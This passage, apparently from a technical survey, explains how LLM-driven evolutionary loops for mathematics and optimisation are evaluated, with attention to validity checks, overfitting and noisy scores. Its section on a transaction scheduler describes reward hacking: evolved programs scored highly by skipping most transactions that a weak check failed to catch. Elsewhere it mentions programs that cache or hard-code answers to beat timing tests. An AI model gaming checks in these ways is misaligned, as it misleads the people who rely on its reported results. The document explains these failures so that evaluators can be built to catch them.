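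AlphaProof provides firmer information than the rating model. When it tries to fill a gap, it may prove the missing step, disprove it or do neither. A disproof means that the sketch depends on something false, even if the rating model rated the sketch as plausible. The system stores each result so that other sketches with exactly the same gap can reuse it.

Using a language model as a judge is fairly safe here because its judgements affect only where the loop searches next. A sketch that the judge overrates may waste several rounds, but it cannot enter the results without passing Lean. Loops in other domains can combine a judge with an exact final check in the same way when the check gives feedback too rarely to guide the search.

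When a written proof already exists, the share of its lemmas proved so far is a more direct measure of progress. *LeanMarathon* breaks the proof into a graph of lemmas and proves those whose dependencies are already complete. The measure is meaningful provided the reviewer has confirmed that the final theorem is the right one. For an open problem, no such graph exists in advance, and a loop may have to abandon the one it builds.

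Unfinished work can be useful even without a rating. In *Eureka*'s tests, the first run proved 83.4% of the entries, and restarting from saved work raised this to 94.2%. On olympiad problems, the number solved rose from 5 to 22 out of 24. Some of that gain must come from the extra attempts rather than the saved work.

### AlphaProof Nexus and the simpler agent

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than 1,200 problems, and volunteers and researchers have translated some of them into Lean. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 open problems then available in Lean. It solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures.

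One of the nine, open since 1996, concerns the set of numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the set that do so in base 4. The question was whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in the sense of lower density. The agent proved that they do not, using powers of 3 and 4 that are close to each other, such as 243 and 256.

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents, all of which use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs and Lean's error messages to correct them:

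| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Evolves a shared archive of sketches |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes |

Agent A is barely an evolutionary loop, since each copy works alone. It edits its file, reads the errors and leaves itself notes for the next session. Agent D, the full version, worked on the open problems. The researchers later tried the other agents on the nine Erdős problems that D had solved.

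Agent A solved all nine. On the two hardest, including the one about bases 3 and 4, D was two to five times cheaper. On most of the others, D cost about twice as much as the simple agents. If anything, the test favoured D, because it left out any problems that A could solve and D could not. So the archive and AlphaProof were worth their cost only on the hardest problems, and nobody knew beforehand which those were. A sensible policy would be to try the simple agent first and use the full one only when the simple one fails.

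The language model mattered more than the agent's design. When the researchers ran agent A with two smaller Gemini models, it solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The researchers expect agent D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

D's model costs were a few hundred dollars per solved problem, plus about $60 for AlphaProof, not counting the 344 failures. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure may well be higher, since a failed search could run for 3,000 sessions before stopping.

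A fixed budget for every problem makes such costs easier to compare. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem for each model, and required the answers in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, about two problems, and the other four solved none. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty, so this rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 9 out of 353.

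## Building an evaluator for optimisation and algorithm design

Optimisation and algorithm design usually produce a program that, unlike a packing, has to work on new inputs, such as next week's deliveries. The evaluator therefore has to run each candidate program on a sample of inputs, called instances, check every answer, and measure the answer's quality or the program's speed.

As in mathematics, most of the work goes into these checks. InfoQ (2026), reporting on AlphaEvolve's general release on Google Cloud, gives the example of fast code with errors that the tests miss. The article also quotes a practitioner who credits the published results mainly to well-designed environments and thinks the language models get too much of the attention.

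### The procedure, step by step

Cloud computing provides a simple example. ADRS (2025), a research blog from Berkeley, describes the problem of running a job on spare machines that cloud providers rent out at discounts of 60–90% but can take back at any moment. A scheduling program decides when to use them and when to pay full price. The job has to finish by a deadline, at the lowest possible cost. An evaluator for this task takes five steps to build:

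1. Define a valid output. The job must finish all its work before the deadline, using only machines that were available at the time.
2. Write the validity check as separate code from the score. It reads the instance and the program's decisions, works out for itself when the job finished, and returns yes or no.
3. Choose instances that cover what the program will meet in use, including tight deadlines and weeks when spare machines are scarce.
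4. Measure the cost of valid outputs only, under fixed conditions.
5. Before the run starts, set some instances aside as a held-out set.

Validity and cost need separate code because an invalid answer is often the cheapest one. For example, skipping a job costs less than running it. A single formula that adds a penalty for lateness to the cost may make it profitable to be late. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* describes this failure and fixes it with a much larger penalty. If no valid schedule can cost more than £500, the penalty for the smallest possible breach has to exceed £500, or a late schedule could beat one that was on time.

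Google's own advice pulls in two directions here. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, so that a wrong candidate gets a failure score however fast or cheap it is. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, because a program that passes four tests out of five is closer to correct than one that passes none. An evaluator can do both if it keeps the two kinds of candidate in separate ranges:

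- invalid: score = (share of tests passed) − 1, which is always below 0
- valid: score = a positive number that rises as the cost falls.

A program that passes four tests out of five then gets −0.2. It can serve as a parent early in the run, but it can never outrank a valid program. A fixed failure score such as −10,000, which Google also suggests, needs more care. If the score is minus the runtime in milliseconds, a correct program that takes 12 seconds gets −12,000, so a loop that ranks by score alone would place the broken program above it.

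The evaluator also has to combine the scores from different instances into one number. Adding up raw scores lets the largest instances dominate, so it is often better to divide each score by a baseline program's score on the same instance. The geometric mean is the right average for these ratios. A program that is twice as fast as the baseline on one instance and half as fast on another has gained nothing overall, and the geometric mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1, whereas the ordinary mean is 1.25.

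Using more problem instances tests each program better but slows the loop. Google Cloud advises keeping each evaluation to about 10 minutes and using staged evaluation when the full test takes longer. According to Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices*, a run needs from about 100 to several thousand programs, and the user should stop and rethink the problem if no trend is visible after about 1,550 programs. At 10 minutes each, 1,550 evaluations would take one machine nearly 11 days.

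### Exact costs, runtimes and simulated outcomes

| Task | Valid output | Usual score | The score also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling known jobs | Every job appears once and breaks no rule | Exact cost or length | Choice of instances |
| Heuristics for routing or packing | A complete route or packing | Exact cost within a time limit | Instances, time limit, hardware |
| Solver design | An answer within a stated error | Runtime | Instances, permitted error, hardware |
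| Fast numerical code | Results that match a trusted program | Runtime | Hardware, compiler, input sizes |
| Scheduling or control with unknown events | Permitted actions at every step | Simulated outcome | Accuracy of the simulator |

A score that can be calculated exactly is the easiest to trust. For example, anyone with a delivery route and a table of distances can add up the route's length and get the same answer. Hardware still matters if the program searching for routes has a time limit, because a faster machine lets it try more routes in that time. Limiting the number of routes it may try, instead of its running time, makes scores comparable between machines.

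The evaluator should measure runtime on the machine that the program will run on. A warm-up run and several repeats make the timing more consistent, but the timed runs need different inputs from the warm-up. Otherwise a program can store its answer during the warm-up and return it instantly. Google Cloud advises checking for runs that finish in microseconds, since a program that fast has probably hard-coded the answer.

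Checking that fast code is correct is harder than timing it. A typical mistake occurs in convolution, which combines two lists of numbers by sliding one along the other. The convolution of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is (3, 10, 8). A much faster method uses the Fourier transform, but if the code doesn't first add zeros to the end of each list, the last value wraps round and is added to the first, giving (11, 10). An evaluator that tests only lists already ending in zeros might miss this mistake.

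A solver needs several checks, because one check can miss errors that another catches. The Robertson problem, a standard test for solvers of differential equations, models three chemicals that react at very different speeds. Their total amount never changes, so the evaluator can test whether a solution conserves it without knowing the right answer. But a program that always returns the starting amounts would also pass this test, so the evaluator must also compare the values with a trusted solution.

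When a task has several goals, Google Cloud recommends using no more than three to five, then rescaling them and adding them up, since ratios can become unstable. The Dutch retailer Coolblue needed accurate demand forecasts for both the next 7 days and the next 28. Its score combined the two periods and penalised forecasts that were too low, because running out of stock was worse than having too much. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, report that 200 iterations cut the error of Coolblue's production forecast by more than 5%.

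### The scheduler that skipped 99 transactions

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that must take effect together. Transactions that touch the same data have to wait for one another, so their order affects how long a batch takes. In a benchmark task used to compare evolutionary loops, a program has to find a good order for the 100 transactions in each of three workloads. Its score is

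1,000,000 / (1 + schedule length)

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on this task 40 times each, as part of a study of how to split a budget between more runs and longer ones. These are the best programs that each system found:

| System | Score | Schedule length | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |
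| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator accepted this because its validity check tested only whether the returned list was a permutation of the transactions it contained. Any list without repeats passes that test, even a list of one. In Python, the check that the benchmark made and the one it needed amount to:

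```
# What the evaluator checked: no transaction appears twice
len(schedule) == len(set(schedule))

# What it should have checked: all 100 appear exactly once
sorted(schedule) == list(range(100))
```

A test before the run would have caught this. The person setting up the evaluator could delete one transaction from a valid schedule and submit the rest. If the evaluator accepts it, the check is incomplete. The same test works for a delivery route missing one customer or a timetable missing one class.

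The score was also suspicious because it was more than four times any earlier result. A lower bound on the schedule length would have let the evaluator flag the score automatically, as the proven ceiling does for the 26 circles. No full schedule can be shorter than the longest transaction in the workload, and working out which transactions must wait for each other gives a tighter bound.

OpenEvolve's exploit is more worrying because it looks like ordinary progress. Its program scheduled two workloads fully and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which put its score only 13% above that of the legitimate program. Checking for large jumps in score or comparing results against a loose lower bound would have missed it. A log of how many transactions each candidate scheduled would have revealed it immediately, so such counts are worth recording even when the score doesn't use them.

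Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs skipped 99 transactions, but they distorted its average too. AdaEvolve's single runs averaged 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If those two runs scored about 21,277 each, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last. Oved and colleagues kept the flawed evaluator to keep their scores comparable with earlier work. Readers of other published scores from this evaluator should therefore check how many transactions the programs scheduled.

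The formula made the problem worse because it rewards each cut in length more as the schedule gets shorter. Cutting the length from 227 to 226 adds 19 points, while cutting it from 46 to 45 adds 463, so a loop that has started to drop transactions gains more from each further drop. Using the negative of the schedule length as the score would have been safer, though it would still have rewarded dropping transactions.

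### Overfitting to the instances

A program can give valid answers and have an accurately measured score, yet perform worse in use because it fits the instances in the selection set better than others. Sometimes the cause is visible in the code, such as a constant tuned to one warehouse. But selecting programs by their scores on those instances can produce the same effect even without such tuning.

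Suppose a loop tries 1,000 routing heuristics that are all exactly as good as the current one over the long run. On any single instance, each one does better or worse by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The average over n instances then has a standard deviation of 5/√n. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's apparent gain is roughly

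3.24 × 5 / √n

The apparent gain is 5.7% with 8 instances and 1.1% with 200, although the true gain is zero. The effect is usually smaller in a real loop because candidates resemble their parents. A deterministic program gives the same answers each time it runs on the same instances, so exposing the error requires testing the winner on new ones.

The split between selection and held-out instances matters as much as the number of instances. Two snapshots of a warehouse taken an hour apart are nearly the same problem, so putting one in each set makes the held-out test too easy. Splitting by date, customer or site gives a more realistic test. For a program that will schedule future work, the held-out set should come from a later period than the selection set.

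An evaluator that can test every possible input removes the risk of overfitting to test instances. For example, the system EPOCH improved a reversible circuit for part of the AES encryption standard, which has only 256 possible inputs. The goal was to reduce the number of T gates, a resource-intensive operation on a quantum computer. EPOCH cut the number from 10,746 to 9,234 by computing shared intermediate results once, and the evaluator confirmed that the new circuit gave the right output for all 256 inputs. The T-gate count is also exact, so the 14% saving doesn't depend on untested inputs.

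### EPOCH and its test on unused inputs

*EPOCH* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few loops that both strictly separate validity from score and have a published test on fresh instances. Each task begins with a contract that fixes what the loop may edit, how the evaluator checks and scores proposals, the budget, and the claims that a result may support. Along with the code for each proposal, the model must state why the change should help, the expected effect, which earlier results support the idea, and what would prove it wrong. For a faster convolution, the stated failure might be a value that wraps round on a rectangular input, and EPOCH tests for that specifically.

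Each check can return pass, fail or unresolved, and a candidate replaces the current best program only if it passes every required check. The unresolved verdict is useful in any loop. If a program cannot start because a graphics card is missing, the run provides no evidence about the program, and a score of zero would put false information into later turns. EPOCH also keeps each failed attempt in its memory, along with the reason it failed, so that the model can avoid repeating it.

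Guo and colleagues compared EPOCH with four other systems on 12 tasks from AlgoTune, a benchmark for speeding up numerical programs. Every system used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 48 model calls per run and three runs per task. The systems had access to only eight inputs per task during the search. For seven of the tasks, the researchers then froze the final programs and ran them on 32 unused inputs, without using the results to guide any further search.

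| System | Score during development | EPOCH's lead in development | EPOCH's lead on unused inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOCH | 0.65 | | |
| AdaEvolve | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| AI-Scientist v1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| AI-Scientist v2 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

EPOCH still led every rival, but its lead over AdaEvolve shrank by two thirds. Overfitting to the eight inputs may explain part of the drop. The two tests also covered different tasks and different sets of final programs, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure overfitting alone.

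One clear reversal is not visible in the average. It occurred on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of numbers by multiplying two smaller tables. This was one of the tasks where EPOCH gained most in development, with a mean score of 0.70, but EPOCH fell 0.27 behind on the unused inputs. On finding the largest structure that two graphs share, EPOCH led by 0.48 on the unused inputs. With only seven tasks, one result of that size can determine whether a small average is positive or negative.

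The winning programs used established methods. For the Robertson problem, EPOCH chose an existing solver suited to reactions that run at very different speeds, and for convolution it chose the zero-padded Fourier method. Each choice raised the score from 0.5 to 1.0. AdaEvolve also found a clean version of the Fourier method, and EPOCH did not outperform it on that task. These engineering gains are useful, but they show only that the loop can choose a suitable existing method.

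It is less clear how much EPOCH's extra checks contribute. On six other tasks, which involved tuning machine-learning models, the full system averaged 77.5 out of 100, and removing the tests designed to prove a proposal wrong lowered this to 35.7. But on each task the worst version is given 0 and the best 100, however close their raw results are. The averages therefore show which version tended to win but are a poor guide to the size of the gain.

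### When a simulator supplies the score

Some programs make decisions whose results depend on later events, so the evaluator has to simulate those events. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among several groups of users. Some groups have a guaranteed speed, and everyone else shares what remains. At each step, a group with a guarantee adds its weight to the score if it reaches its target and subtracts half its weight if it misses, no matter how narrowly. The score also rises with the remaining users' speed and falls slightly with each change of allocation.

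Such a score contains a policy decision, because it gives a near miss no more credit than a complete failure. When a group's signal becomes so weak that no share of the capacity would reach its target, the best response is to cut that group to its minimum and give the capacity to others. One evolved program does this, and in a test on real 5G equipment the other users' speed was 228.6 megabits per second, up from 158.2 under the best fixed split. The same program would be a poor choice under a contract that paid for partial delivery, so whoever writes the score has to know which contract applies.

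The hardware test matters because the program relied on the simulator's figures. When the researchers made the simulated radio link 10% less efficient without telling the program, the share of missed targets rose from 2.4% to 79.9%. Changing one line of the program reduced the share to 2.2%. A similar test takes little compute for any simulated score. Before the best program is deployed, the evaluator can rerun it with each important constant shifted by a plausible error, and reject it if its score drops sharply.

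In a harder version with four guaranteed groups, each program ran on 16 simulated patterns of signal strength and was scored by its lowest result. This discourages programs that do well on average but fail badly in one situation. On 200 unseen patterns, the programs that evolution produced from scratch averaged 0.327, well below the 0.613 scored by a rule the researchers had written by hand. Evolution that started from the handwritten rule reached 0.677. A good existing program is therefore worth using as the starting point as well as the baseline.

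Reading the winning code can reveal faults that can't be identified from the score. One evolved program assumed that a unit of capacity could carry about 12 megabits per second, five times the simulator's maximum. When the researchers corrected only that number, the program's score on the search patterns rose from 0.323 to 0.726.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's engineering

Solutions are easier to keep valid when the loop can edit only a part of the system that can't make them invalid. In one example, Google used AlphaEvolve to improve Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved function only ranks them. A bad function might waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine that is too small.

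The function is short enough to work through by hand. With c as the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m as the share of its free memory,

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

A job that would use half of a machine's processor capacity and half of its memory gets −3. A job that would use 10% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory gets about −9, because the machine would have too little memory left for other jobs to use its remaining processors. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the function favours machines that the job would fill evenly.

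During the search, a simulator replayed past workloads. Google then tested the function on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, and measured its effect again after deployment. According to Novikov and colleagues, the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise go unused. The percentage is small, but the evidence is the strongest of any of these cases because the results from the simulator, the unseen workloads and the live system agreed.

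| AlphaEvolve's task | What protected correctness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking machines for jobs | Only machines that can run the job are ranked | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Dividing a matrix multiplication into blocks | Only the block sizes change | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time for Gemini |
| Rewriting low-level code for attention, a core step in language models | Random inputs during the search, then expert review | Up to 32.5% faster |
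| Simplifying an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Formal verification methods and the chip's designers | Unnecessary bits removed |

For the block sizes, Google collected real input shapes from its engineers, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. The work took days instead of the months engineers had previously needed. The chip result is modest, because tools used later in the design process found the same simplification independently.

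In their May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips and report several new savings. In Google's Spanner database, a better rule for merging stored files cut excess data writes by 20%. Insights into compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, reduced the space that software takes up by nearly 9%. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a memory cache, whereas an earlier human effort had taken months. Another project aimed to produce valid solutions more often. A neural network for planning electricity flow had produced feasible plans 14% of the time, and the evolved version did so more than 88% of the time.

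Companies outside Google report gains too. The logistics firm FM Logistic improved its warehouse routes by 10.4% over a system it had already optimised heavily, which saves more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius also report that the payments company Klarna tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The software company Kinaxis cut runtime by more than 90% on benchmark data. These figures are weaker evidence than Google's Borg measurement because they come from customers in a product announcement that gives little detail about the problem instances.

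### Heuristic contests

Programming contests provide an independent evaluator and skilled human opponents. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs heuristic contests on problems too hard to solve perfectly. Entrants can generate their own practice inputs, but the site ranks their programs on hidden ones.

In 2025, Lange and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve on ten past AtCoder contests. They started it from programs written by another Sakana AI system, ALE-Agent, and it raised the average score by about 2.3%. In a contest about drawing a net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible, the improvement would have moved the entry from fifth place to second. A language model may have seen published solutions to past contests during training, which makes them weaker tests. The strong starting programs also make it hard to tell what ShinkaEvolve could have done alone.

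Live contests avoid the problem of published solutions. In July 2025, an OpenAI system came second to the programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the ten-hour heuristic final of AtCoder's World Tour. In December 2025, ALE-Agent won one of the site's regular contests against about 800 entrants. It writes and refines many programs in parallel, and its prompts include expert knowledge of standard search techniques.

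These results are better evidence about whole systems than about which evolutionary method is best. Comparing the methods requires giving each system the same model and budget. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports such a comparison on nine optimisation problems, and its own system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of them.

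## Handling noisy scores

The evaluator for packing 26 circles always gives the same packing the same score, but most evaluators of agents can score the same agent differently from run to run. An agent that solves 30 of 60 tasks today may solve 33 tomorrow with the same code. A loop that keeps any change that raises the score will therefore sometimes keep one that had no effect and record it as a gain.

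### Sources of noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect by running each coding agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model and the code around it.

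The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that should make a model always choose the most likely next token. In two such runs on the same task, a model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then went on to "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. The search covered a single file and led to a fix in the wrong place, while the check covered a whole directory and led to a correct fix.

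A small sample of tasks adds noise to a score, because another sample might have been easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this noise from the randomness of the model's outputs. Suppose one agent always solves half of all possible tasks and always fails the other half, while a second agent has an even chance on every task. On 100 randomly chosen tasks, both have an expected score of 50% with a standard error of 5 points. Repeating the test on the same 100 tasks would average away the second agent's error, but the first agent would get the same score each time, so the repeats would neither reduce nor reveal its error.

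Simulators add random events. In the mobile-network experiments, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari chose each search's winner by its score on 16 simulated patterns of signal strength, and a different 16 might have produced a different winner.

Machine load changes runtimes and also a language model's answers, because a server processes requests in batches and the make-up of a batch affects rounding. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, scored one unchanged instruction many times on the same 600 school mathematics problems, with the model always set to choose the most likely word. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%, and between two runs, up to 9.8% of the answers changed from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct.

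Averaging reduces all these errors, but it does not correct a judge that always favours long answers. Results also vary between whole runs of a loop. On one task, Oved and colleagues found that the system that looked worst with one run was the best with forty runs.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

As with the 1,000 equally good routing heuristics, the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and Hu and Tang work out its size for a loop that keeps one current best version. On each turn, the loop proposes K candidates and scores them and the current best on the same n items, where an item is one task or question. The gain it measures for the top-scoring candidate is then too high, on average, by

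overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

The symbols are:

- s is the true spread, the standard deviation of the candidates' real gains over the current best.
- v is the variance per item of each candidate's own error, so the error in its average over n items has variance v/n.
- σ = √(s² + v/n) is the spread of the measured gains, apart from the error that all candidates share.
- h² = s²/σ² is the share of that measured variance that is real.
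- κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.
- c is the shared error, which comes from the current best's luck on these items and shifts every measured gain equally. Its average, E[c], is 0 on fresh items.

The top-scoring candidate beats its group's mean by σκ on average. Only a fraction h² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. Animal breeders use the same correction, the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

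As an example, take four candidates, a true spread of 3 points (s = 0.03), a variance of v = 0.05 and 16 fresh items. The error variance is 0.05/16 = 0.003125, which corresponds to a standard error of 5.6 points, nearly twice the true spread. Then σ is 6.3 points and h² is 0.22, so the overstatement is 0.78 × 6.3 × 1.03, or about 5 points. More items help in two ways:

| Items | Measured lead over the group | Real lead | Overstatement |
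|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.53 | 1.46 | 5.07 |
| 64 | 4.22 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| 256 | 3.41 | 2.80 | 0.61 |

With more items, the overstatement shrinks and the loop picks better candidates. A perfect evaluator would find a lead of 3.09 points, and using 256 items comes close to that. Proposing more candidates raises the real lead but also the overstatement. With 16 candidates and 16 items, the real lead is 2.5 points and the overstatement is 8.7.

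The formula describes the top-scoring candidate whether or not the loop keeps it. The scores of the candidates it keeps are inflated even more, because a candidate worse than the current best is kept only if noise raises its score enough. For example, a single candidate that is really 5 points worse than the current best has a 16% chance of scoring higher on a test with a standard error of 5 points. When it does, its score is too high by 7.6 points on average, so the log shows a gain of 2.6 points although the agent has become 5 points worse.

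### What happened in real loops

Hu and Tang tested this on loops in which Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. On each turn, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on the selection set, which stayed the same throughout the run. Hu and Tang measured the real effect on a held-out set of 600 items.

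In some runs, every rewrite was scored on the held-out set. The starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question.", and the first rewrite often improved on it. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Because most of the rewrites in such a loop are harmful, choosing among them by noisy scores can lower accuracy. When rewrites were scored on 16 items, the top scorer's real lead over its group was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

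They then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs per condition. The table gives results for the plain keep-if-better rule after 20 turns. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, in points.

| Model size and task | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
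| 1.5 billion parameters, question types | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, question types | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, bank messages | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, school mathematics | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The fall was statistically significant in three of the four rows and just missed significance for bank messages. A log can be misleading, as it was for bank messages with 16 items, where scores on the selection set rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

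A loop that starts from a good version has less room for real improvement, so luck accounts for more of the reported gain. When a newer Qwen model started from a competent instruction with 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, but the real changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

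The formula was fairly accurate on average. For changes that a loop accepted on its first turn with 16 items, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points once the effect of acceptance was included, and the observed overstatement was 9.1. But it was several points off for individual tasks. The experiments also covered only instructions and tasks with fixed answers. An agent that works through many steps adds randomness, so its scores probably need more correction.

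### How a lucky winner gets locked in

The formula fits the first turn best because later turns reuse the selection set. The current best was chosen partly because it was lucky on those items, and its old score still includes that luck whenever a new candidate is compared with it.

For example, suppose the current best has a true accuracy of 60% but got 12 of 16 items right. A challenger with a true accuracy of 65% has to get at least 13 right to replace it. If the challenger's luck is independent, it has about a 13% chance of doing so. If the current best had got a more typical 10 right, the challenger would have needed 11, with a 49% chance. In practice, two versions of one instruction share some of their luck, which makes a lucky score less of an obstacle.

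Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their results are consistent with it. Across the runs where they scored every rewrite, the share that beat the current best on the selection set fell from 61% on the first turn to 1.7% in the second half of the run. The share that beat it on the held-out set fell only to 16%, but this is weak evidence of many missed improvements because most of those rewrites were ahead by less than the held-out test could resolve. The share with a clear lead fell to 2.3%, close to the 1.7% on the selection set. It is still unclear whether lock-in does much harm.

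One remedy, scoring the current best again on new items along with its challengers, made things worse when Hu and Tang tried it in one setting. They drew a fresh selection set on every turn. Over three runs, the loop accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the set was reused. Held-out measurements showed that 39% of the changes accepted on fresh sets were harmful, compared with 25% on a reused set, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Lock-in had apparently kept merely lucky challengers from replacing the current best. The test was small, and the runs with fresh items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

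Older work on noisy evolutionary search faced the same trade-off. Some evolution strategies let a parent compete with its offspring, so a parent with one lucky score can block progress for a long time. Others discard every parent after one generation, which removes overrated parents but sometimes good ones too. Hu and Tang also point to ParamILS and irace, two established tools for tuning the settings of algorithms, which re-evaluate the current best on new problem instances so that evidence about strong settings accumulates. A loop can do the same by adding items each time the current best faces a serious challenger and scoring both on all the items so far. The threshold then becomes more reliable as the run goes on, because each comparison adds to the earlier evidence instead of replacing it.

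An archive also reduces lock-in, because a lucky agent gets extra chances to be a parent but doesn't shut out the others. In DGM's rule for drawing parents, an agent that scores at the midpoint has a sigmoid value of 0.50. With 60 tasks, the standard error near a score of 50% is about 6.5 points, and a score that much too high raises the sigmoid value to 0.66. The agent's selection weight goes up by nearly a third, then falls as it has children. The winner's curse still applies in full at the end of the run, when somebody picks the highest-scoring agent.

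### More items or more runs

A larger selection set reliably makes the reported gain more accurate, but it doesn't always improve the result. On question types, 256 items gave larger real gains than 16, though the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much with 64 items (19.8 points) as with 256 (20.4 points). In mathematics, there was little to gain with any number of items.

When the number of evaluations is fixed, each extra item also leaves fewer for search. Hu and Tang gave the prompt optimiser GEPA 1,000 evaluations on question types. With 16 items, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the reported gain was 15.9 and the real gain was 18.9. The small set allowed about ten times as many attempts at a better prompt, which seems to have made up for choosing less well among them. MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, chose from nearly the same instructions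 whatever the size of the set, so a larger set could improve only the choice among them. Using 256 items instead of 16 about doubled its real gain on question types, from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but required 16 times as much evaluation.

The alternative to new items is to run the same ones again. Suppose D is the variance per item that comes from differences between items and R the variance that comes from random outputs. With n items and m runs of each,

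variance of the average = (D + R/m) / n

If D is 0.05 and R is 0.15, a single run of 600 items has a standard error of 1.8 points, while three runs of the same 200 items have a standard error of 2.2 points for the same number of evaluations. New items are therefore preferable to repeated runs when they are available. If only 200 items are available, running each three times still helps, because it reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.2.

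Bjarnason and colleagues work out how many runs of all 500 SWE-bench tasks are needed to tell two agents apart. They assume the typical variation they measured, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

| Real difference | Runs of each agent |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 1 point | 36 |

Nine runs of the 500 tasks take 4,500 attempts per agent, far more than most loops can run for each candidate. These figures also don't account for the choice of tasks, so they show whether one agent is better on those 500 tasks but are weaker evidence about new ones.

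Scoring each candidate only once can mislead a search. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved pipelines of small coding models in which one model writes code and another repairs it after seeing the error messages. The search scored each pipeline once on 25 problems, so a single lucky answer added 4 percentage points. McAndrews later ran the main configurations five times on a full set of 164 problems, and the averages were 5% to 7% below the earlier single-run scores. The best evolved pipeline fell from 106 solved problems to an average of 98.2, only about four more than a simple pipeline built by hand.

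The winner's curse probably explains part of the drop, but it can't explain all of it. The score of a plain model that no search had selected also fell, from 82 to 76.6. A single run of an unselected model should score too low as often as too high, so something else may have differed between the two sets of runs.

McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate, or setting the temperature to 0. Averaging is safer, because Bjarnason and colleagues found as much variation at temperature 0 as at normal settings, and one of their models solved 20.4% of tasks at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% normally.

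### Comparing versions on the same items

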